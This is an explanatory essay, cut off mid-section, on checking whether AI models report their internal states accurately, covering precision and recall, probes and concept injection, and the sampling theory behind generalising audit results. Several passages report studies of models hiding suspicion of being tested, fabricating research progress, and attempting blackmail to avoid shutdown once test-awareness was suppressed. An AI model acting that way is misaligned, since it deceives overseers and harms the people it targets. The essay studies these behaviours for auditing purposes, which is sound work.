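# Sampling and generalisation when checking whether AI systems report their own internal states accurately

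## What it takes to check a model's report about itself

A self-report is a statement that an AI model makes about its own internal state. For example, a chatbot may add "I am unsure" to an answer, or say that it notices an unusual thought. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make such statements whether or not they are true, because they learned to write from text in which people describe their own minds. Researchers therefore compare self-reports with independent evidence of the state. What they can conclude depends heavily on which cases they compare.

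Suppose a model answers 10,000 factual questions and says "I am unsure" on 500 of them. Those 500 are the flagged cases, and the other 9,500 are unflagged. To check whether the phrase means anything, auditors first define being unsure in a way that doesn't rely on the model's own report. They ask the model the same question 20 times and count it as unsure if fewer than 18 of the answers agree. They then run this test on 100 flagged cases drawn at random, and the model counts as unsure in 90 of them.

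Ninety of the 100 sampled cases were actually unstable, so probably around 450 of the 500 flagged cases are too (about 83% to 94%, allowing for sampling error). The auditors have learned nothing yet about the 9,500 cases that weren't flagged.

| | Answers vary (state present) | Answers stable (state absent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model said "I am unsure" | about 450 | about 50 | 500 |
| Model did not say so | unknown | unknown | 9,500 |
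| Total | unknown | unknown | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the state was present. From the top row, this is 450 of 500, or 90%. Recall is the share of cases with the state present that the model flagged. It uses the left-hand column, so it requires the number of unstable answers the model did not flag. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the state that the model flagged, and it uses the right-hand column. The base rate is how often the state occurs in the target population, meaning all the cases about which the auditors want to draw a conclusion, here the 10,000 answers.

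The auditors have measured only precision, and models with very different recall could all have the same 90% precision. If a share *m* of the 9,500 unflagged answers is also unstable, recall is 450 / (450 + 9,500*m*).

| Unflagged answers that are unstable | Unstable answers missed | Recall | Base rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 83% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 950 | 32% | 14% | 0.6% |
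| 30% | 2,850 | 14% | 33% | 0.7% |

The auditors' 100 checks would give the same result in all three rows. Recall varies widely because there are 19 times as many unflagged cases as flagged ones, and each additional percentage point of instability among the unflagged cases adds 95 missed cases. The false-positive rate barely changes, so a low rate doesn't show that recall is high either.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in the internal workings of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept on only about 20% of trials. But it never claimed to notice one on 100 control trials with nothing planted, so its claims to notice something were trustworthy in that test.

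A model that reports a change every time has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%. As Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, its answers carry no information about whether anything changed. Its precision would equal the base rate, which could make the model look accurate if changes are common.

Base rates also explain why precision measured in a laboratory carries over poorly to ordinary use. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a disturbance at one of ten positions in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, named the right position on 66% of the planted trials and wrongly named one on 12% of the clean trials. At those rates, if half of all trials contain a disturbance,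 at most 84% of the model's position reports are correct. If only 5% do, the ceiling falls to 22%, even though the model is the same.

### Where the independent evidence comes from

Everything above assumes that auditors can tell when the state is present. Without independent evidence of the state, a true report and a merely plausible one score the same, as Ferrara observes. This evidence is called a reference reading, and auditors can get it from the model's behaviour, from its activations, or by planting the state themselves.

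The repeated questions in the example give a behavioural reading of the model's uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, likewise propose that a model that says it is uncertain should be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They score a model's confidence in an answer *A* as 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict *A*. If 6 of 20 repeats contradict it, confidence is 0.7.

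Turning that score into a yes or no requires choosing a cut-off. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeats each question ten times and counts a model as sure if nine or ten answers match. The example's cut-off of 18 out of 20 follows the same standard. Results near the cut-off will vary from one test to the next. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would pass the 18-of-20 test only about two times in three.

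A behavioural reading also captures less than the word "unsure" may suggest. A model can repeat the same wrong answer 20 times, a weakness of the method that *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The auditors' definition counts that model as sure, so it is accurate when it doesn't report being unsure. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is a separate property.

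Between reading a prompt and producing a word, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. If a pattern in the activations reliably accompanies a state, a researcher can look for that pattern without asking the model. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built such detectors, called probes, for four emotional or attentional states, including happiness and interest. For happiness, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions while instructed to act happy, then again while instructed to act sad, and used the difference between the average activations as a scale.

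They then tested the scale itself by pushing a model's activations up or down it and having a second model judge which of two replies sounded happier (or more interested, and so on). The judge picked correctly between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state, with a median of 82%. So the probes do measure something, though at the low end the judge did not do much better than guessing.

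Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used it on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, but Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% on ordinary user conversations. If the descriptions are accurate, recall for these suspicions, meaning the share that Claude reported, was at or near zero on the coding evaluations. But the tool sometimes invents details, so some of the 16% may be false positives. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

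An auditor who reads a model's activations after asking about its state may also be checking the report against a state that the question helped to create. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model to rate its state from 0 to 9 shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and that asking about the length of its last reply shifted it by as much. Where the ratings did follow the probe, a reading taken before the question explained 2% of the variation in the ratings, on average, and a reading taken just after it explained 13.6%.

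When experimenters plant a state in a model, they know the correct answer in advance. Lindsey's method, concept injection, adds the activation pattern of a known concept to the model's own activations. Ferrara altered internal components of eight openly available models and compared their answers with those from sham runs with no alteration. The models' reports were no more accurate than guessing. In the two models where Ferrara trained a probe on the same activations, it detected the alteration with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so those activations did contain evidence of the change. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same with a planted pain state that changed the model's behaviour. Apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did.

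Each kind of reference reading works for only some states. Repeated questioning detects states that change the model's answers, so it would miss a passing thought that doesn't. Researchers can build probes only for states they have thought to look for and can produce on demand, and they can plant only states they know how to create. Lindsey cautions that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or normal use. If a model says "I notice an unusual thought" unprompted in an ordinary conversation, auditors may have no good reference reading, and then they cannot fill in any cell of the table.

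The readings also sometimes disagree where they overlap. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured confidence in the same chains of reasoning in three ways and correlated each measure, step by step, with how decisive the wording was. The correlation was 0.445 for a measure based on the probabilities the model gave to each word, 0.210 for one that drew on its hidden states, and 0.163 for repeated sampling. An audit using only the first measure would therefore rate the model as considerably more faithful than one using only the last. Auditors should choose the reading before they see the results, and name it whenever they report precision or recall.

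### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A model's report about itself can be right for the wrong reason. Lindsey calls a self-report accurate if it describes the internal state correctly, and grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but its report is probably not grounded, since it learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its own architecture. Some reports are neither accurate nor grounded. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe how it did so, and the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times.

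This distinction matters for the example of the 10,000 questions. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. If the model in the example did this, the auditors would still find 90 unstable cases in their 100 and record the same precision as before, because its answers about obscure people do tend to vary. But if the model then learned one of those people's birthdays thoroughly, its answers would become stable, and it would still say "I am unsure" because the name is as rare as ever.

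Agreement between report and state cannot separate these two models. An experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes to match, or trace what produces the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) took the second approach in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a language model to choose products for 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences (such as how much a character minds a noisy washing machine), but never trained it to state those preferences. The model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately report the preferences behind them. Partway through training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

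They then took 32 matched pairs of models, one accurate about itself and one not, and measured how far the same internal components drove both the models' choices and their reports about themselves. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This is evidence of a shared cause, which grounding requires, but only for simple preferences that the experimenters had trained into the models.

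A self-report can also be grounded without being accurate. When Martorell and Bianchi shifted a model's activations along a probe's scale, its self-rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend at least partly on those activations. But the ratings hardly tracked the state the model had been in before the question, and they were often more closely related to the probe for a different state than to the probe for the state being rated.

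Researchers disagree about which causal routes to a self-report should count. Comșa and Shanahan accept a model that infers its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from the text it has just written. Lindsey would exclude that, because anyone reading the text could make the same inference. Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, wants a model to explain itself better than another model could with the same resources. The route may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to sort good answers from doubtful ones, but it matters when the questions change. For example, a rule that treats answers about rare names as unstable will fail wherever rarity doesn't predict instability.

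### What the auditors want to know

Asking whether a model's self-reports are accurate combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the flags are right. Checking flagged cases answers this, and the 100 checks in the example are enough for a usable estimate. This question matters most to someone who pays reviewers to go over every flagged answer, because each false flag costs money.

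Anyone who lets unflagged answers through without review needs to know whether the model flags the states when they occur. Checking more flagged answers cannot show this. The auditors would also have to test unflagged answers, most simply a random sample of them.

Neither result necessarily holds for cases outside the test, because small changes can make a large difference. When Lindsey left out the explanation that someone might be injecting thoughts, and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the planted concept in 2 of 50 trials (4%), compared with about 20% with the original wording.

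The confidence behind a model's hedging phrases also changes with the subject matter. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used repeated sampling to estimate how confident each of 13 models typically was when it used a given phrase. They then measured how far that typical value was from the model's actual confidence on new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. How well a phrase like "I am unsure" keeps its meaning across sets of questions therefore varies between models, so auditors have to measure it for each model they check.

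## When checked cases support a general conclusion

When the auditors in the example concluded that about 450 of the model's 500 flags are correct, they were also judging 400 flags they had never looked at. Philosophers call this enumerative induction, which means inferring that what holds of the observed cases of some kind holds of all or most cases of that kind. In the classic form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on *The Problem of Induction*, the premise is that a number of Fs are all G, and the conclusion is that every F is G. The auditors instead infer a proportion, concluding that about 90% of all the flags are correct because 90% of the flags they observed were.

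People reason like this constantly. Henderson, in the newer entry of the same name, gives the example of people expecting a loaf of bread to nourish them because similar loaves have done so. But inferences of this form can be good or bad. If one passenger on a moving bus is travelling north, we can conclude that everyone else on board is too, but if ten passengers all have birthdays on prime-numbered days of the month, we learn almost nothing about the eleventh passenger's birthday.

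In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that nothing could justify generalising from observed cases. Logic alone can't prove that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, because they might not. Past resemblance can't justify the inference either, because relying on it assumes that the past is a guide to other cases. Auditors can run an evaluation without answering Hume, but one attempt to answer him is useful to them because the dispute over it is about what a sample must be like before anyone may generalise from it.

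### The sampling argument

The philosopher Donald Cary Williams published the argument in 1947, and David Stove defended it in 1986. Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, explain it with barrels of balls. Suppose a barrel holds 100 balls, 99 of them red, and you know nothing else about it. You should be 99% confident that the next ball you pull out will be red. Few people dispute this inference from a known population to one of its members.

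Suppose a barrel holds 100,000 balls, a third of them blue, a third yellow and a third black, and we draw 1,000. Most of the possible sets of 1,000 balls have roughly the same mix of colours as the barrel. In about 96% of them, the share of blue balls is within three percentage points of a third. Campbell and Franklin say that a set with roughly the same mix as the barrel matches it.

If most sets match the barrel, then the barrel matches most sets, so someone who doesn't know what is in the barrel can reason from a sample back to the whole. Williams imagined a second, enormous barrel that contains every possible set of 1,000 balls. Taking a sample from the first barrel is like pulling one set out of the second, and since most of the sets match the first barrel, this one probably does too. In the same way, if 95% of 1,000 observed ravens are black, then probably about 95% of all ravens are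 black.

The argument relies on counting and doesn't assume that nature is uniform. Peden, in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, works through the mathematics. If a share *p* of a large population has some property, the fraction of possible samples of size *n* whose own share falls within ε of *p* is approximately

erf( ε √( *n* / 2*p*(1 − *p*) ) )

where erf is the error function, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 1,000 does about as well for a million cases as for a billion. The least favourable value of *p* is 50%, which gives the following figures.

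| Sample size | Samples within 1 point of the true share | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The auditors' 100 flags do better than the top row because 90% is far from 50% and the auditors checked a fifth of all the flags. If 450 of the 500 flags are correct, about 96% of the more than 10^107 possible sets of 100 contain between 85 and 95 correct flags.

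The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier drawn a more cautious conclusion from the same mathematics. In *Reasoning from Samples*, he defined induction as reasoning from a random sample to the whole lot, and called a sample random if the method of drawing it would, in the long run, take every individual equally often. Someone who uses such a method will be nearly right more often than far wrong. But in a Lowell Lecture of 1903 he explicitly denied that this made any particular conclusion probable.

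Statisticians usually take a range such as the auditors' 83% to 94% to mean, as Peirce did, that if many auditors drew samples and calculated ranges by this method, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. That interpretation only makes sense if the method of drawing samples can be repeated. Williams and Stove wanted to make a claim about a single sample, however it was obtained, and their critics thought they had left out a necessary condition.

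### Whether the sample has to be random

Alice Ambrose, reviewing Williams in 1948, objected that even if most possible samples match the population, we would also need some assurance that any one sample was as likely to be drawn as any other. Frederick Will likewise argued that year that we have no reason to expect one of the more numerous kinds of sample unless those kinds are also drawn more often.

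M. B. Brown and Marcus Giaquinto raised the same problem against Stove in 1987. Brown added that any evidence for the fairness of our sampling would itself be inductive, which would make the argument circular. Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are not black, but that those ravens live in remote places, are hard to spot, and look like other birds. A large sample of ravens would then probably contain too many black ones, even though most large sets of ravens are representative.

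Some versions of the argument state the condition. Oseroff (2017), in *A Brief Response to Dr Eugene Earnshaw*, quotes the computer scientist Bipin Indurkhya's wording of the principle, which applies only to a sample "drawn randomly" from the population. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some Remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, argued that Stove's proof depends on this assumption without stating it, and that stating it brings back Hume's problem.

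Campbell and Franklin reply that we don't need to know that a sample is random, as long as we have no reason to think it unrepresentative. Suppose you take your 1,000 balls from the top of the barrel. If a reliable person who has just looked inside tells you that the top layer is mostly blue, you should stop expecting an even mix. Without such information, you should still expect an even mix, because there are far more representative sets than unrepresentative ones. Similarly, if a dog fetches a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls, you should expect a red one unless you have reason to think someone trained the dog to avoid red.

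They also think that the critics ask for too much. If knowing that a sample is unbiased means knowing that it matches the population, we would already have to know the population and would not need induction. Williams called this demand "extortionate and self-contradictory". Giaquinto's ravens are possible, but the word "probably" in the conclusion already allows for that. The possibility counts against the inference only if it has some real likelihood.

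The reply does not justify careless sampling. In farm trials, researchers assign seeds to plots at random, and Campbell and Franklin agree that they should, because soil often varies across a field. Nobody randomises the colour of the seed packets, since there is no serious chance that it affects growth. Similarly, pollsters cover different districts because they know that views differ between them, but a chemist measuring the density of a new substance has no need to repeat the test in different countries.

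Indurkhya described a sealed room containing a million black and white balls. Someone inside passes out one ball at a time and takes each one back, and after 3,000 turns 95% of the balls passed out have been black. Indurkhya thought that no rational person would conclude that 95% of the balls in the room are black, since the person inside might be using the same two balls over and over. Campbell and Franklin agree, but say this is because the set-up is suspicious, which is a reason to doubt the sample. Any real grounds for thinking that someone is tricking you are enough, even if they aren't definite.

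### How well the reply holds up

Campbell and Franklin's most general argument is about the form of the inference. Defenders of random sampling reason that most large random samples match the population and this is a large random sample, so it probably matches. Campbell and Franklin say it is just as good to reason that most large samples match the population and this is a large sample, so it probably matches.

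The two inferences have the same form, but the second is much easier to undermine. Peden points out that the share of possible samples that are representative can be very different from how often a given method produces a representative one. A biased method might never produce one. If you collect 20,000 grains of sand through a filter that favours grains low in silicon, what you know about the filter is a better basis for inference than a fact about sets of 20,000 grains in general, because it is more specific. People who run evaluations nearly always know something about how they got their cases, so they can rarely rely on the general fact alone.

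A sample doesn't have to be chosen at random if the choice has no connection with the property being checked. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes a tube of 100 white balls in single file. Someone picks a position at random and paints that ball black. If you then always take the ball at the left-hand end, you still have a 99% chance of getting a white ball, because the black ball's position was random. By the same reasoning, auditors could check the first 100 flags in a log if they knew that the wrong flags were scattered through it at random. But logs are often sorted by subject, and Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of a model's hedging phrases can change with the subject. Subject can therefore affect whether a flag is wrong, so Campbell and Franklin's standard rules out checking only the first 100 flags in a sorted log.

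The same paper raises a more serious objection to the argument as an answer to Hume. Imagine that a philosopher visits a newly discovered planet with more than a million birds and collects 250,000 of them. She knows nothing about the rest. To show that her sample is probably representative, she has to treat every possible sample as equally likely. She can justify this only by the principle of indifference, on which we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. But by the same principle, she could give equal probability to a demon having rigged her sample to be unrepresentative and to no demon having done so. The probability that her sample is representative would then be no more than 50%.

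Campbell and Franklin would call the demon a bare possibility that countless others cancel out. That seems right in practice, but it is hard to say exactly why one way of dividing up the possibilities is better than the other, so it remains open whether the argument answers Hume.

Auditors can mostly avoid this problem by having a computer number the flags and pick 100 at random, so that every set of 100 has the same chance of being chosen. This gives the critics the premise they asked for, and it also makes the result more useful to other people. On Campbell and Franklin's view, probability depends on what you know. A reader who has no idea how a company chose its 100 test cases might be entitled to generalise from them, while a reader who knows that an employee picked the most impressive ones is not. This view may be right about what each reader should believe, but an audit needs to convince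 readers who know how it was done.

### Deciding what to test before looking

A random sample can still mislead people who decide what to look for after they have seen it. Peirce therefore had a second rule, predesignation, which requires choosing the property before examining the sample. To show why, he took the first name listed on each of pages 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 of a biographical index. The index gave birth and death dates for four of the five people. Three of the four were born in a year ending in zero, and three died in autumn. All four died on a day of the month divisible by three (the 12th, 3rd, 24th and 18th).

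It would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of eminent people are born in years ending in zero, since the real figure is about one in ten. Peirce explained that any sample resembles the whole lot in most respects but differs from it in countless others. If you search a sample for something striking, you will find one of these differences.

Auditors can also be tempted to adjust their definition of "unsure" to suit the results. The sampling argument applies if they fix the cut-off at 18 matching answers out of 20 and then find that 90 of 100 flags are correct, but not if they try several cut-offs and report the one that makes the model look best. If auditors look at 20 unrelated features of their 100 flags, and each has a 5% chance of showing a misleading pattern, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

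Peirce also said, in a 1908 draft of *A Neglected Argument*, that the test sample should contain none of the cases that suggested the hypothesis. For example, an engineer may ask for an audit after noticing that a dozen flags were remarkably accurate. Those flags prompted the audit, so the auditors shouldn't count them as part of its evidence.

### Samples from one part of a population

Some properties don't carry over from a sample even when the sampling is random and the auditors chose the property in advance. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show this. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. If we generalise from green, we expect the remaining emeralds to be green, but if we generalise from grue, we expect them to be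 blue.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, answer that green generalises reliably and grue does not when two conditions hold. The sampling must be random, and picking an object for the sample must not change any object's properties, apart from whether it is in the sample. They call the second condition domain stability. They simulated drawing 100 objects from 10,000, the same sizes as the auditors' sample and target population. For an ordinary property, the share of the sample that had it differed from the share of the population by just under 4 percentage points on average in the worst case, when half the objects had the property. They also tested a property modelled on grue, which an object has if it is in the sample and green, or outside the sample and not green. When all or none of the 10,000 objects were green, the shares with this property differed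 by 99 percentage points.

Auditors can violate the domain stability condition by asking a model about its state, because Martorell and Bianchi found that asking can change that state. They violate the random sampling condition for a claim about all 10,000 answers if they sample only the flagged ones.

Indurkhya connected this second problem with grue. He argued that if a sample comes from a fixed part of a population, any conclusion about the whole population is open to a generalised version of Goodman's paradox, however large the sample is. In the audit, for example, the model had reported all 90 of the unstable answers that the auditors found. All 90 therefore fit the description "the model reported it", but they also fit a contrived, grue-like description: "the auditors examined it and the model reported it, or the auditors did not examine it and the model missed it".

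Suppose that 30% of the unflagged answers are unstable, as in the last row of the earlier table. There are then 3,210 unstable answers that the auditors haven't examined, and the model missed 2,850 (89%) of them. For most of these 3,210 answers, the contrived description that we would normally ignore is right and the natural one is wrong.

Taken literally, Indurkhya's conclusion is too strong. Every sample comes from the past, so it would rule out any conclusion about tomorrow, including whether the model's flags will still be accurate. Campbell and Franklin say that there is no general reason to distrust samples whose members are close together in space or time, and that most generalisations from such samples have turned out well. We learned from experience where they have failed, as with the colours of swans or the opinions of voters. So whether a sample from one part of a population can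 stand for the rest depends on what we know about the subject.

### The role of facts about the subject

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that facts about the things in question justify every inductive inference, and that a general form such as "some As are B, therefore all As are B" never does. Marie Curie, for example, examined a few specks of radium chloride and inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride. She could do this because nineteenth-century research had shown that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. No such fact applied to the size of the specks, so she couldn't have concluded that all samples of radium chloride are tiny.

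Norton says that without background facts, we can't tell how the series 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. It could be the odd numbers, which continue with 9, the odd primes with 1 included, which continue with 11, or the decimal digits of 359/2,645, which continue with 2. But if we know that the numbers came out of a lottery machine, we know that each of the remaining numbers is equally likely to come next.

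The general schema does little to help on its own. In *Material Theory Responses*, a reply to critics, Norton says that it will almost always give a false result if F and G can be anything we like. It looks dependable in textbooks because their writers pick examples, such as green emeralds, for which they already know it works. Peirce had noticed something similar, though he did not think such knowledge was essential to induction. In the 1903 lecture he said that birds resemble one another more than fishes or mammals do, which makes any induction about birds stronger, while orchids are extraordinarily varied.

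Norton counts the fact that someone drew a sample at random among the background facts that can justify an inference, but he doesn't require random sampling in every case. As Peden notes, Norton has not said in print that we must know a sample is unbiased, although evidence of bias defeats an induction. Like Norton, Campbell and Franklin let background knowledge decide when a sample is good enough. But they think we may generalise from a large sample until we find a reason not to, while Norton wants a fact that supports the generalisation.

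Norton also distinguishes two ways an induction can go wrong. Someone who has seen only snowy winters in a place with a stable climate can reasonably bet that the next winter will be snowy, and still lose. If the climate is warming, making the bet is itself a mistake. The auditors could lose a reasonable bet about the flags. If only 425 of the 500 were correct, a random draw of 100 would still include 90 or more correct ones about 8% of the time. They can make this less likely by checking more flags. Generalising to the unflagged answers would be a mistake from the start, because nothing they know justifies it.

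### What 90 correct flags out of 100 support

On all of these views, the auditors can conclude that about 90% of the 500 flags are correct. They drew the 100 at random from the flags, they fixed the definition of "unsure" beforehand, and few of the possible samples would badly mislead them. They would need some reason to think that next month's flags or a different hedging phrase are similar to extend the conclusion to those.

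The auditors cannot conclude from this sample that the model knows when it is unsure, meaning that its recall is high. They checked only flagged answers, so all 90 unstable answers they found carried a flag. Generalising from those 90 would give a recall of 100% even if the model had left many other unstable answers unflagged.

Campbell and Franklin's permissive standard doesn't support generalising from a sample of flagged answers. They accept that it would be reasonable to reject a sampling method that can't pick up cases of the relevant kind, or that is known to favour one kind over another. Choosing from the flagged answers has both faults, because the model has already sorted the answers before the auditors start.

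A weaker claim is that the model's reports about itself are right about 90% of the time, counting the absence of a flag as a correct report when the answer is stable. The 100 checks don't support this claim either, because it covers all 10,000 answers. If 1% of the unflagged answers are unstable, the reports are right in 98.6% of cases, and if 30% are, they are right in 71%. They would be right in exactly 90% of cases if 10% of the unflagged answers were unstable, but the model's recall would then be only 32%.

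A lack of evidence that the flagged and unflagged answers differ would not justify treating the flagged ones as typical, because flags are meant to mark answers that are different. If the flags work at all, unstable answers are more common among the flagged cases than among the rest, so the sample is skewed. If the model flags answers regardless of how stable they are, then the flagged cases are typical and about 90% of all 10,000 answers are unstable. The model has then flagged only about 450 of some 9,000 unstable answers, a recall of 5%. Recall can therefore be high only if the flags work, in which case the sample is skewed.

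There is also direct evidence that the states models report differ from the ones they don't, which is a further reason to suspect bias. An auditor could still argue that a general ability to notice uncertainty best explains 90 correct flags, but would have to rule out other explanations, such as a habit of hedging about obscure names.

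## Why the states a model reports differ from those it does not

A flagged case appears in an audit's results only if several conditions are met. The state behind it has to occur during the test and be available for report, meaning that the model can draw on it when making statements about itself. The model has to put the state into words, which usually requires someone to ask about it. The auditors then need a reference reading for the state, and they have to keep the case in their analysis.

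Modest differences at each stage compound. Suppose 1,000 states occur, half of them easy to describe and half hard. If an easy state has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five remaining stages and a hard one has a 60% chance, about 164 easy states and 39 hard ones will reach the final analysis. Easy states will then make up 81% of the checked cases, compared with half of the states that occurred.

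### Which states occur

Auditors choose the test prompts, and the prompts influence which states arise. For example, Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words detected far more signs that Claude suspected it was being tested during coding evaluations than during ordinary conversations.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In 71% of runs, the model remarked in its reasoning that this was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model made such remarks in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

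The suspicion was correct, and it affected what the model did. But auditors who used only staged scenarios would collect many accurate reports of a state that ordinary users rarely provoke, and few reports of the states common in everyday use.

### What a model has available to report

People can describe only a little of what their brains do. You can say what you plan to cook tonight, but not how you are keeping your balance. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar division in Claude by searching for activation patterns that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

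Their method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change. For each layer of the model (one of the steps in which it processes text), they measured how a small change in the activations *h* would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*), for all *t′* ≥ *t*

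Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every word, produces a ranked list of words. An activation may push the model towards a word in one prompt only because of what that prompt asks for, so *J* is averaged over 1,000 prompts to isolate the activation's general tendency to make the model eventually say that word.

Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high among these words just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby".

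The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's words, so some link between the two is guaranteed. To test for a further link, they recorded the pattern that appears when a user asks the model to talk about a concept, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping one concept's J-space part for another's put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong swap of the rest did so in only 5%, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed. So the J-space part does have a special role in reports.

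The J-space holds little at a time. About 25 directions are active in a typical case, many of them belonging to the same idea, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. While the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and this number did not grow as the list went on. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached, probably because the J-space was holding the category.

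The researchers removed the J-space's ten most active directions at every position, across a band of layers, to find out what a model can do without the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in passages about as well as before. But when they removed the directions across the widest band, its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and it summarised, translated and wrote sonnets worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working.

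A state can affect what a model does without the model being able to report it. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, so its report was wrong about the language guiding its writing.

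The researchers acknowledge that the lens finds directions only for concepts the model handles as a single token (a word or fragment of a word). It therefore misses many ideas that take several tokens, though the researchers describe ways to extend it. Its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and they can't be sure whether those layers hold nothing reportable or hold something the lens can't read. The figures of 25 directions and 10% could therefore be too low.

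In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited from outside experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see many parallels with their theory that information becomes conscious in people when it enters a small "workspace" that the rest of the brain can use. They thought 25 concepts was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items, but noted that later experiments reduced the number to a few coherent ideas. Other commentators are less sure that the J-space counts as a workspace. This dispute matters little to auditors, who need to know only that a small part of a model's activity supplies most of its reports.

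Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes and believe them. They suspect that the J-space has a similar blind spot, though they say the evidence is still limited. They cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. If they are right, a model may give a false report of an unavailable state instead of no report.

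### What a model puts into words

A model can fail to mention a state that is available to it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded one of its teams. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-space at that point and found "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply didn't mention the search results and described research progress it had made up.

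Zou and colleagues traced part of this step to specific attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the position the model is working on. In the task where they planted a disturbance at one of ten positions or at none, they looked for heads that controlled whether the model reported a disturbance at all. They recorded every head's output with and without a disturbance, then trained a selection procedure to find the 32 heads whose outputs made the most difference when swapped between the two runs. These "gate heads" were about 3–4% of the heads in each model.

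The researchers switched the gate heads off by replacing their outputs with those from a clean run, while leaving the disturbance in place. They switched the heads on by inserting their outputs from a disturbed run into a clean one.

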